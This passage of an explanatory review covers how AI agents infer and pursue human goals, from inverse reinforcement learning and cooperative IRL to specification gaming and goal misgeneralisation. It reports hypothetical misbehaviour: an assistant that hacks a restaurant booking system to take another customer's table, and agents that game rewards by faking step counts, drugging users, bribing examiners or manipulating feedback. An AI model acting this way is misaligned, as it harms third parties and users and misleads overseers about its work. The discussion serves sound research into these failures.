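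The conclusion is a little too harsh on GPT-4o. GPT-4o named an average of 4.1 goals when given a tenth of the actions and 1.8 when given all of them. Picking that many at random would have included the true goal roughly 28% and 13% of the time. GPT-4o must have made some use of the actions, because it still included the true goal about 45% of the time while naming fewer than half as many goals. GPT-OSS's lead at the start is also partly an effect of the scoring, because GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average while the landmark program named 1.3.

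It is also doubtful that plausibility explains the failures. More than half the problems involved stacking blocks labelled with letters, and general knowledge gives no reason to expect someone to want block P on block A. GPT-4o's explanations suggest less sensible causes. It favoured the first goal on the list, and it often named a relevant fact but then assigned probabilities that ignored it. GPT-OSS usually worked out how the blocks would be arranged after the observed actions and compared the result with each goal. It generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o, so the important difference may be how much work each model did before answering.

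If a model gave too little weight to actions, the flaw would be harder to detect in a home. The model would usually be right, because most people who take out flour and turn on the oven are baking something to eat. Watching the cook matters most in the unusual cases where the model would fail, such as when the cook pours out a cup of salt, which suggests the dough isn't for eating.

### Barnett's argument

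Some researchers think that, because language models have learned so much about what people want, we should worry less that human values are too complex for anyone to write down for a machine. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, examined this worry in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because the instruction left out everything else Mickey cared about.

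Barnett distinguished an AI that understands human values from a function that people can use to evaluate outcomes, since an AI might understand what people value but lie about it or stay silent. GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers when people asked whether an outcome was good, and usually did what they meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett therefore argued that GPT-4 was on the way to providing a function that could evaluate outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person, and that MIRI's researchers should consider this part of the problem easier than they had thought. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand them.

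Yudkowsky replied that predicting human judgements had never seemed the hard part. He said the complexity of values mattered because it made them harder to build into a system's goals. Another commenter compared Barnett's proposal to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which is also easy to program but doesn't make a powerful AI do what that person recommends. Defenders of Barnett's view answered that, unlike a stranger on the phone, a language model could be part of the AI itself, where it would have access to the AI's reasoning and could keep up with every decision.

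Yudkowsky and a commenter also disagreed about whether text covers the right values. Yudkowsky would want a powerful AI to have unusual values, such as a preference for having little impact on the world, and doubted that ordinary human writing contains them. The commenter objected that people do write about these ideas, so a model can learn the concepts even if few people live by them.

Barnett makes a strong argument that an agent can know what people generally want. The argument leaves open whether the agent acts on that knowledge, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's reply. It also depends on someone describing the outcome.

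### From people in general to one person

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews text world models, such as simulators of a household or an online shop. Some of these models predict a person's replies instead of a computer's. The survey calls this *user modelling*, which includes tracking how someone's preferences, intentions and progress on a task change during a conversation.

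One system in the survey, Pep, learns how preferences correlate across a population, then uses Bayesian inference to choose which questions to ask a person it has never met. If people who want their knives in a particular order usually care where the pans go too, Pep can learn something about both preferences from one answer. Another system, PAHF, asks about ambiguous requests before acting and accepts corrections afterwards. Its developers found that neither asking nor accepting corrections was enough alone. An agent that only asked questions could keep relying on an old answer after the person's preferences had changed.

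Researchers often train such agents with simulated users, because real people are slow and expensive. But a chatbot playing a user tends to be too cooperative. Tarek Naous and colleagues trained a model on 384,000 real conversations to behave more like the people in them. When this model replaced a simulated user based on GPT-4o, the agents' success rate dropped sharply. Li and colleagues warn that researchers often use another language model to judge how realistic a simulated user is, so a better score may only show that the two models agree.

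### What people leave out

Even real conversations contain only what people choose to say. A host may write that the dinner was for friends to catch up when it was mainly to show off the new kitchen. An agent can learn from many writers' text that people do such things, but not whether this host is one of them.

A model that learns from text learns common ways of doing things better than unusual ones. If a family keeps its flour in the freezer to protect it from moths, an assistant that relies on what most households do will keep moving it to the cupboard. A model may also fail to use relevant knowledge unless someone asks for it, as the Grounding Gap study found with the feelings people associate with abstract words.

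When people talk, they leave out most of what everyone present can see. Someone who has watched the speaker packing books will understand "Could you pass that from the sofa?", but a person reading the transcript has almost no way to tell what "that" is. A cook who tells a robot to "put everything back where it came from" doesn't mention the onion on the knife, because the cook can see it and assumes the robot can too.

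## Why behaviour leaves high-level goals undetermined

A cook who takes out flour and a cake tin and turns on the oven is almost certainly baking a cake. But the cake could be for a friend's birthday, for sale, or just to pass a wet afternoon. Suppose the agent gives these goals prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the baking example, the three actions had a combined likelihood of 0.21 for someone making a cake, whatever the cake is for. Multiplying each prior by 0.21 gives 0.126, 0.063 and 0.021, and dividing these by their sum gives back 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent has therefore learned nothing about why the cook wants a cake.

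This does no harm while the plan is working, because all three cooks need the same help with the eggs. But if the oven breaks, the right help depends on the cook's goal. A good helper would buy a cake for the birthday, warn the customers that their order will be late, or suggest another pastime.

Watching for longer would often reveal the person's goal, since someone with customers may print labels and someone preparing for a birthday may buy candles. But it wouldn't always be enough. Several theorems show that even an agent that knows exactly what a person would do in every state of an environment can't work out from this alone what the person wants.

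### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Most of the theorems come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a form of inverse planning in which the agent infers a reward function instead of choosing from a list of goals. A reward function assigns a number to every possible event, and the person tries to get the highest total. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), noted that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. One of them gives every event the same reward. Every action the cook could take is then optimal, so this reward function fits baking a cake and throwing the flour away equally well.

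Ruling out constant rewards doesn't remove the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a large family of reward functions that all produce the same behaviour. Take any reward r, attach an arbitrary number Φ to each state, and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ, the discount factor, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. The new reward pays a bonus for reaching a state and takes it back on leaving. If "batter in the bowl" has a high Φ, r′ rewards the cook for mixing the batter and charges the same amount, adjusted for the delay, for putting it in the oven. The best plan stays the same, so an observer can't tell r from r′.

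The broken oven shows a more troublesome ambiguity. Suppose the oven normally produces a good cake nine times out of ten, and compare two cooks whose rewards depend on how the cake turns out.

| | Cook who wants a cake | Cook who enjoys baking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the cake turns out well | 10 | 9 |
| Reward if the cake fails | 0 | 9 |
| Average reward from baking, working oven | 9 | 9 |
| Average reward from baking, broken oven | 0 | 9 |

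Baking is worth 9 to both cooks when the oven works, so they make the same choices. If the oven is broken, the first cook should go to a bakery, while the second can carry on mixing and decorating. Either reward function fits the cooks' behaviour equally well while the oven works, but an agent that learned the wrong one could give the wrong help when the oven is broken.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this for the three usual assumptions about how people choose: they always take the best action, they follow the softmax rule, or they follow a variant in which they also value keeping their choices random. Under all three, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it. But if the transition probabilities differ at all, the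 best behaviour for the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be best for the true one. Even a tiny change can make the error as large as their measure allows.

Extreme rewards make that last result possible, though it sounds implausible. Suppose a cook values a good cake at 1,009 and a failed one at −8,991. Baking in the normal oven is again worth 9 on average. If the oven's success rate slips from 90% to 89%, baking is worth −91, and the cook should stop. Hardly anyone values cake this way, and a sensible prior would nearly rule it out. The theorem therefore describes what behaviour proves, but it is a poor estimate of how often a well-informed agent would go wrong.

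Watching the same person in several environments helps an agent infer their goals. According to a review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the environments differ enough, the inferred reward will transfer to new ones even though the agent hasn't identified it completely. An agent that had already seen the cook cope with a power cut would have some idea what to do about the oven. An agent that lives with people can see such disruptions, which it would miss if it only studied recordings of things going well.

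### Separating wants from mistakes

All of this assumes that the agent knows how people turn their wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which stands for everything that leads from the reward to behaviour, including biases and lapses of memory. The planner turns the reward into a policy:

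p(R) = π

The agent can observe π but has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Their most striking example reverses both parts. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose a cook can take a cake out after 30 minutes, when it is done, or after 60, when it is burnt. An ordinary cook assigns a reward of 1 to the good cake and −1 to the burnt one, and chooses the option with the higher reward. A reversed cook swaps these rewards but always chooses the option with the lower one. Both take the cake out after 30 minutes. Watching them in other kitchens wouldn't help us tell them apart, because they make the same choice everywhere.

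Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the reversed pair is almost as simple as the original, since it adds little more than two minus signs. Other absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the cook wants nothing and has a planner that always produces exactly this behaviour. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the cook does and 0 for anything else, so the cook never makes a mistake.

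A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify people's biases. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program would need the size of that effect for each product and person. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are simple in a reasonable programming language, but they only argue informally that the realistic pair is more complex.

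People still routinely judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and they often agree. When a cook burns a cake and swears, everyone in the room concludes that the cook didn't want it burnt. But swearing is also behaviour, and it can't distinguish this cook from the reversed cook, who swears too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible, and that these did not come from observation alone. An agent needs some of these assumptions before it can learn anything about goals from behaviour.

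### When the agent has the wrong model of the person

Engineers usually assume the softmax rule, but it doesn't cover systematic mistakes. If an optimistic cook starts a two-hour cake an hour before the guests arrive every week, an agent that expects only random mistakes will conclude that the cook doesn't mind serving it late.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the effect of such errors by simulating people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. They simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, an agent that wrongly treated a biased person as softmax-rational could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

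An agent with the right model of a person's bias could learn more about their preferences than it would if the person were perfectly rational. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver who has to merge. A far-sighted driver does the same thing whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver reveals the preference by starting to overtake on the right if they like speed and staying in lane if they don't. An agent that identified the type of bias but not its exact strength also did better than one that assumed random mistakes.

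No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors stay small. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. It is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the agent's model predicts, but whose reward the agent gets badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the agent's data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further condition, the average error has a limit:

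average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

Here c is a positive constant that depends on how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If it holds, the agent's guesses about the reward steadily improve as its model of human behaviour becomes more accurate.

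Skalse and Abate are much less optimistic. By their analysis, an agent that assumes the softmax rule can be wrong about how reliably people choose well and still rank all courses of action correctly, but it can't safely be wrong about anything else. A slight error about how much people discount the future, or about how they think the world works, can produce a very large error in the reward. They object that Hong and colleagues never establish that strong log-concavity usually holds, and that Hong and colleagues assume the data fit only one reward function. This objection is serious because Hong and colleagues' bound applies only after something else has removed the ambiguity that the broken oven exposes. But Skalse and Abate's result is again about the worst case, and Hong and colleagues found in simulations and with data from real people that small errors in the model did not lead to large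 errors in the reward.

An agent can also be wrong about a person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't properly assess the cheaper of two packages and buys the flashy one. A robot that doesn't realise this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one available and updates towards the opposite of the true reward. People also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's errors assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed, which is a bad assumption for beginners, such as someone baking their first cake.

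Explicit feedback has similar problems. Anca Dragan gives an example in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), a talk about her AI safety work at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only that there is a reservation and gives a thumbs up. An agent that assumes the user knew about the hack will infer that the user approves of hacking.

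### Goals that refer to a person's own picture of the world

The arguments so far have assumed that the right goal is among those the agent can consider. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it might not be. Much of what people value consists of *latent variables*, things they never observe directly but infer from signs. The birthday baker wants a friend to be happy. When the friend smiles, asks for a second slice and phones the next day, the baker infers that the friend is happy and that this explains all three.

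An agent could predict the smile, the slice and the phone call just as well from other variables, such as the friend's manners, how long ago they had lunch, and how often they usually phone. If nothing in its model corresponds to happiness, the agent can't infer that the baker wants the friend to be happy, because it can't represent that goal or assign it a probability. It may instead infer the nearest goal it can represent, such as making the friend smile. It would then do well on most birthdays, but on a bad one it might encourage the guests to tell jokes when the friend would rather talk.

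Wentworth's *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* points out that the world consists of quantum fields, but people want high-level things such as cakes, friendships and a quiet evening. They still wanted these things after physicists replaced one theory of matter with another. An agent therefore has to connect these things to whatever its own model contains, and keep the connection when the model changes.

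The agent also has to identify which parts of the world express what the person wants, and no single part contains everything the person expresses and nothing else. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI learns what its user wants from what is typed on a keyboard, but a cat sometimes walks across the keys. After a software update, the AI ignores the cat's typing but also ignores some confusing messages that the user meant to send.

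A commenter replied that common sense already deals with cats on keyboards. The commenter argued that AI systems will need common sense for almost any useful task, and can learn it because it helps with prediction. Wentworth answered that the parts of common sense useful for any task may not include the parts that human values depend on. Language models have since strengthened the commenter's case, because a model trained on people's writing has had to predict sentences about happiness, regret and cats. But the model's concept of happiness may not match people's, as Coelho Mollo and Millière warned about grounded states in general.

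### Are some concepts natural?

A more general reply, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, is that the world itself favours certain concepts, so any system that predicts it well will end up with roughly the same ones. *Natural Latents* (2025) formalises part of this as the question of when one agent can be sure that its latent variables translate into another agent's, if both make the same predictions but may explain them differently.

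Consider a tray of buns. The oven's heat explains why the buns on the left and the buns on the right are equally brown, and once you know the heat, looking at the left side tells you nothing more about the right. You could also estimate the heat fairly well from either side alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*:

- **Mediation:** given the variable, the two parts of the world are independent of each other.
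- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation. If an agent and a cook both predict the buns well, their concepts of heat should therefore match, though they still have to find out which word refers to which variable.

A friend's happiness meets the theorem's conditions less well. It may explain why the smile and the phone call go together, but a polite friend also smiles at a dry cake, so the smile alone doesn't reveal it. With years of evidence of many kinds, happiness might come close to meeting the second condition. Until then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that translation will succeed, though it may still succeed for another reason, such as two people having similar minds.

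Empirical evidence comes from comparing neural networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge on.

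Other researchers doubt how deep the convergence goes. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues retested the claim after correcting for larger models' inflated similarity scores. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared, but the models' nearest neighbours for each item still matched increasingly well. Two models might both place a birthday cake closest to a wedding cake, for example, but differ in how far they place either from a loaf of bread. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the correction itself can make the overall trend disappear, so whether models converge overall remains unresolved.

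*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters represent their input in similar ways but reason about it differently. On one common measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so the models' design may account for much of the resemblance. The comparison is hard to interpret, however, since untrained models may look alike simply because they haven't learned to do anything with their input.

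None of these results directly tests the claim that matters for the friend's birthday. Two networks can agree with each other and still differ from the baker, and most of the comparisons use fixed texts and pictures. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence between models that predict the results of actions is largely unexplored. The evidence gives some reason to expect a network's concepts of ordinary things such as cakes and ovens to match the baker's, but much less reason to expect its concept of happiness to match.

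### Better priors and better questions

One remedy is to give the agent the assumptions that people share, which it can learn from text. This can't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because writing is also behaviour and the agent must still assume that people mostly mean what they write. But that assumption is modest, and it is enough to rule out the reversed cook.

Shared assumptions are less help in telling whether someone is baking a cake for a birthday, for a sale or to pass a wet afternoon, because all three reasons are normal. A prior of 0.6 for a birthday may be accurate, but an agent that always assumes a birthday will still be wrong four times out of ten.

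It would do better to ask, "Who is the cake for?" The three cooks handle the flour in the same way but would answer differently, so the question distinguishes their goals. Questions work less well when people can't examine what they are being asked about. *The Pointers Problem* opens with an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one world, a genocide is under way in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it. The person ranks the worlds about equally because the AI hadn't identified the genocide as the difference to point out.

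### Treating the goal as unknown

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell proposed in 2016, combines watching, asking and helping in one calculation. It describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal, θ. Together they try to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

where aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ is the robot's. The robot starts with a prior over goals, b(θ), and updates it after each thing the person does:

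new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(aᴴ | s, b, θ)

This is ordinary inverse planning except that the likelihood also depends on b, what the robot currently believes. A cook who notices that the robot believes something false can act just to correct it, for example by putting candles on the counter before the cake needs them. The correction benefits both the cook and the robot because they share the reward.

The robot then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across the goals it still considers possible. The table applies this to the broken oven, with invented rewards. Asking loses the robot one point for the interruption, but it then gives the right help.

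| Robot's action | Birthday (0.6) | Sale (0.3) | Pastime (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a cake | 10 | −5 | −5 | 4.0 |
| Warn the customers | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Suggest another pastime | −5 | −5 | 10 | −3.5 |
| Ask, then help | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

The robot asks because the usefulness of each option depends so much on the cook's goal. If the oven were working and the cook needed an egg, the same help would suit all three goals, and asking would only be a nuisance. If the cook had gone out and could not answer, the robot would buy a cake.

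The calculation depends on which goals it includes and how accurately it models the person. The table leaves out, for example, the possibility that the cook is baking to make the house smell pleasant before a buyer views it. The robot would need to ask an open question to discover that goal. Dragan says that keeping a range of possible rewards protects an agent from some false conclusions. If a user has liked answers with a few emojis, for example, the agent should stay unsure whether the user would like many. But Dragan warns that an agent will still infer the wrong things when people's feedback is systematically biased. It may also become confident in those conclusions and so have no reason to ask.

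### When agents talk to each other

Asking helps only if an agent can hold a useful conversation. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) tested whether conversation brings two agents' world models into closer agreement. They added messaging between agents to PARTNR, a set of simulated household tasks. Separate copies of the same language model control a four-legged robot and a humanoid, which start in different rooms. Each keeps its own record of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen. Only the humanoid can clean things, fill them or switch them on, so the two often have to cooperate.

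The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 80 tasks. The second column shows how often both agents chose the same action on the same object when planning at the same time. The last column shows how much overlap there was between what each agent had seen by the end, where 1 means they had seen exactly the same things.

| | Tasks completed | Same action chosen | Messages per task | Overlap in things seen |
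|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 71% | 94% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Each message uses up a turn | 53% | 1.5% | 3.8 | 0.67 |
| Messages are free | 41% | 22% | 13.4 | 0.65 |

Talking nearly eliminated duplicated work among the agents, but they completed fewer tasks. When each message used a turn, the success rate also fell by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large. The lost turns can't explain the decline, because the success rate didn't recover when messages didn't use turns. The agents mostly used these messages to repeat nearly identical status reports.

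Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the failures to what the agents said. In the version where sending a message used up a turn, neither agent had seen 337 of the 511 objects and places they mentioned. Each agent added what it heard to its picture of the house, so the two pictures ended up further apart, whereas without those mentions the messages would have brought them closer together. Some of the mentions may have been reasonable guesses about where things would turn up, since the researchers counted guesses and inventions together. The tasks also had a generous limit of 10,000 simulator steps, so the silent agents probably lost little by duplicating work.

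The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and no person took part. Both agents received the same written instruction, so neither had to infer the other's goal. The study therefore provides evidence about how well agents agree on the state of a house, which should be easier than inferring a goal. Training might help, and *LLawCo* (2026) introduces a separate version of PARTNR for that purpose, with dialogue and 2,000 training tasks.

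### Keeping a shared record

People who work together build up *common ground*, the things that each knows and knows that the other knows. A cook who has already mentioned Sam's birthday can say "he hates coconut" and expect a friend to understand that "he" is Sam. Language models are poor at establishing common ground. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research that found that models lack the conversational habits that build it, and that people and models worked together better after researchers adapted the models to use more of these habits. In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) test whether models can set up a reference to something in a shared space and still use it correctly later in the conversation.

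Kwok, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose that a robot and a person should build and update a world model together, in a form the person can inspect. The robot would use speech, gestures and gaze to commit to an interpretation of the scene and the person's intentions. The model has to be simple enough to update in real time but rich enough to capture what matters between people. Engineers had to write the explicit models in older systems by hand, so Kwok and colleagues suggest combining logical rules with neural networks that learn from experience. Their position paper reports no experiments with such a robot. *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue* (2026) presents a related system that turns a conversation into a series of short texts or simple pictures that a model can consult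 later.

In the kitchen, the record might contain the line "cake for sale on Saturday". A cook who was baking for Sam could correct it before the oven broke. If the wrong guess were hidden in a neural network, the cook would discover it only when the robot phoned a nonexistent customer. But the cook can correct only what the record contains. If the line is "birthday cake for Sam", the cook will probably approve it without noticing that it leaves out why the cake matters, which is that Sam has had a miserable year and the cook wants him to feel remembered.

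## Why knowing a goal does not ensure pursuing it

Suppose the cook corrects the record, so the robot now knows why Sam's cake matters. The robot can use this fact to predict what will happen next, just as it would use a fact about the oven. Whether it helps Sam depends on how it ranks the futures it predicts.

An agent that plans with a world model chooses the action *a* with the highest expected reward, given everything it knows:

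chosen action = the *a* that maximises E[ R | a, knowledge ]

The robot knows what the cook wants, but this affects its choice only if it affects the expected reward. If training has rewarded the robot for every cake it delivers on time, it may buy a coconut cake from the nearest shop, even though it could explain that Sam hates coconut. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning rules this out by definition, because the person and the robot receive the same reward, but with a real robot somebody has to make its reward match the person's.

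Understanding what someone wants does not make an observer want it too, as Steven Byrnes (2025) illustrates in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and how to get it, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want ice cream. Hunters work out what an animal is trying to do so that they can kill it. Byrnes thinks people overlook this because most of us have social instincts that make us care what others want. A machine has no such instincts unless its design or training supplies them.

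### Rewards from measured consequences

Byrnes was replying to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), in which David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue that future agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Today's chatbots learn partly from people rating answers before anyone has acted on them. An expert might approve a recipe that makes a dry cake, or reject an odd recipe that would have made a delicious one. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure what actually happened. People can supply these measurements too, for example by reporting whether the cake was tasty.

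No single measurement would suit an assistant that has to pursue whatever goal its user names. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that picks and combines measurements to fit the goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. A simple version would be a weighted sum:

reward = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

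Each *m* is a measurement and each *w* is that measurement's weight. The agent learns to maximise the reward, while the user's satisfaction or dissatisfaction slowly adjusts the weights. In this way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning.

In the kitchen, the robot might start with a high weight on the number of objects it puts away. If the cook complains about finding a knife with onion on it in the drawer, that weight falls and the weight on clean cutlery rises. Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. They argue that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other when someone exploits a loophole. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect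 alignment" and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

### Built-in costs

LeCun's six-module design puts the agent's motivation in the cost module, which Meta AI describes as having two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is fixed and computes the agent's immediate discomfort, for example from damage to its body or from breaking a built-in rule. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so the agent can reject a plan that will cause trouble later. The agent's ultimate aim is to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

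An earlier post by Byrnes, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, collects LeCun's suggestions for what to build in. A robot could feel something like hunger when its battery is low and something like pain when a force overloads its joints. It could also be curious and have social drives, such as enjoying people's company and praise and finding their pain unpleasant. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that learning can't make the agent drift towards bad behaviour, although the configurator may adjust the cost's influence from one task to another.

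The two proposals have opposite weaknesses. Silver and Sutton let feedback correct a bad reward, but the agent can then change its own reward by influencing the person who gives the feedback. LeCun's design prevents this, but experience then can't correct a mistake in the intrinsic cost.

Neither proposal has been tested much in physical settings. Silver and Sutton sketch an adjustable reward but do not build one. V-JEPA 2, which comes from LeCun's line of research, controlled a real robot arm, but its only cost was the distance from a goal photograph. Its success with cups is evidence that a robot can plan to reduce a cost, but not that anyone can write a cost that makes a robot care about people.

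### Gaming the measurements

Byrnes's first objection is *specification gaming*, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. In the standard example, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners collected points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race.

The fitness assistant could do something similar. If its reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, it could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward counts hours of sleep, it could drug the user. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent another measurement to game, because it could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

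Byrnes thinks adjusting a reward's weights doesn't help if every available combination of measurements rewards some dangerous behaviour. Byrnes imagines a reward with a hundred weights and calls the range of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

LeCun's social drives are harder to assess because he describes them so briefly, so Byrnes guesses how an engineer might build them. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict the scores, and the engineer freezes it and puts it in the intrinsic cost. The robot could then get a perfect score by strapping people to beds and giving them a steady supply of heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it. Those people would be nearby, happy, free of pain and praising the robot.

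The frozen network has presumably never seen such a scene and might score it badly. But an inventive agent searches widely for plans with a low predicted cost, so it will tend to find any case where the network or the critic wrongly gives a low value. In another of Byrnes's examples, the robot discovers that videos with certain strange textures get higher scores than real happy people do, and watches them on a loop. This example fits LeCun's proposal less well, because the intrinsic cost there is computed from the perception module's description of the world instead of raw video, so the robot would first have to make that description wrong.

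Byrnes says that engineers write reward functions in code, which makes them much cruder than a person's understanding of a goal. But code can call on a language model, and if Barnett is right, such a model could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. It would rate the paint shaker and the heroin as bad outcomes. Byrnes replies that the agent could still game a learned judge by looking for outcomes the judge gets wrong. That seems right, but a judge with only obscure weaknesses is still much better than a step counter. Byrnes's examples show that simple measurements make bad goals, not that every reward function an engineer could build would be dangerous. Byrnes believes a safe one probably exists, partly because some people are both highly capable and kind.

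### Agents that keep the skill but not the goal

Even a perfect reward function may not produce an agent that pursues what it rewards. Many agents plan using a learned estimate of how much reward each plan will bring, which LeCun calls the critic, rather than the reward function itself. This estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person has never taken it and thinks taking it is a bad plan. Refusing is good for the person, but an engineer who had designed that reward system would find that the person was not pursuing what it rewards.

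*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only way to earn points was to get the coin, which was worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

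The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a 2023 follow-up, *CoinRun*, a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect better dodging.

Other games produced similar results. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a third game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. They had trained in mazes with more chests than keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests,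 which only delayed the reward.

The CoinRun agents could not tell "get the coin" from "go right" during training, since both earned the same points. An observer who infers rewards from behaviour faces the same ambiguity, but here it affected the agent that was learning from the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to seek the coin anywhere if training placed it at random within the last fifth of the level. The mouse needed more variety, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

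In the 2023 follow-up, the agent continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, with no new rewards to show which outcome would earn points. It learned to go back for coins that the standard agent missed. An agent that detects when two possible goals require different actions can therefore sometimes recover the intended one.

The CoinRun agents perceived their surroundings and acted in them, so perception and action don't guarantee the right goal. Similarly, a kitchen robot trained where the mug cupboard was always to the left of the sink might skilfully carry mugs to the left of every sink. But a kitchen is very different from a two-dimensional video game, and homes vary more than the training levels did. The experiments also don't show an agent ignoring a goal it knew about, because nobody had told the agents what their designers wanted and there is no sign that they represented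 it.

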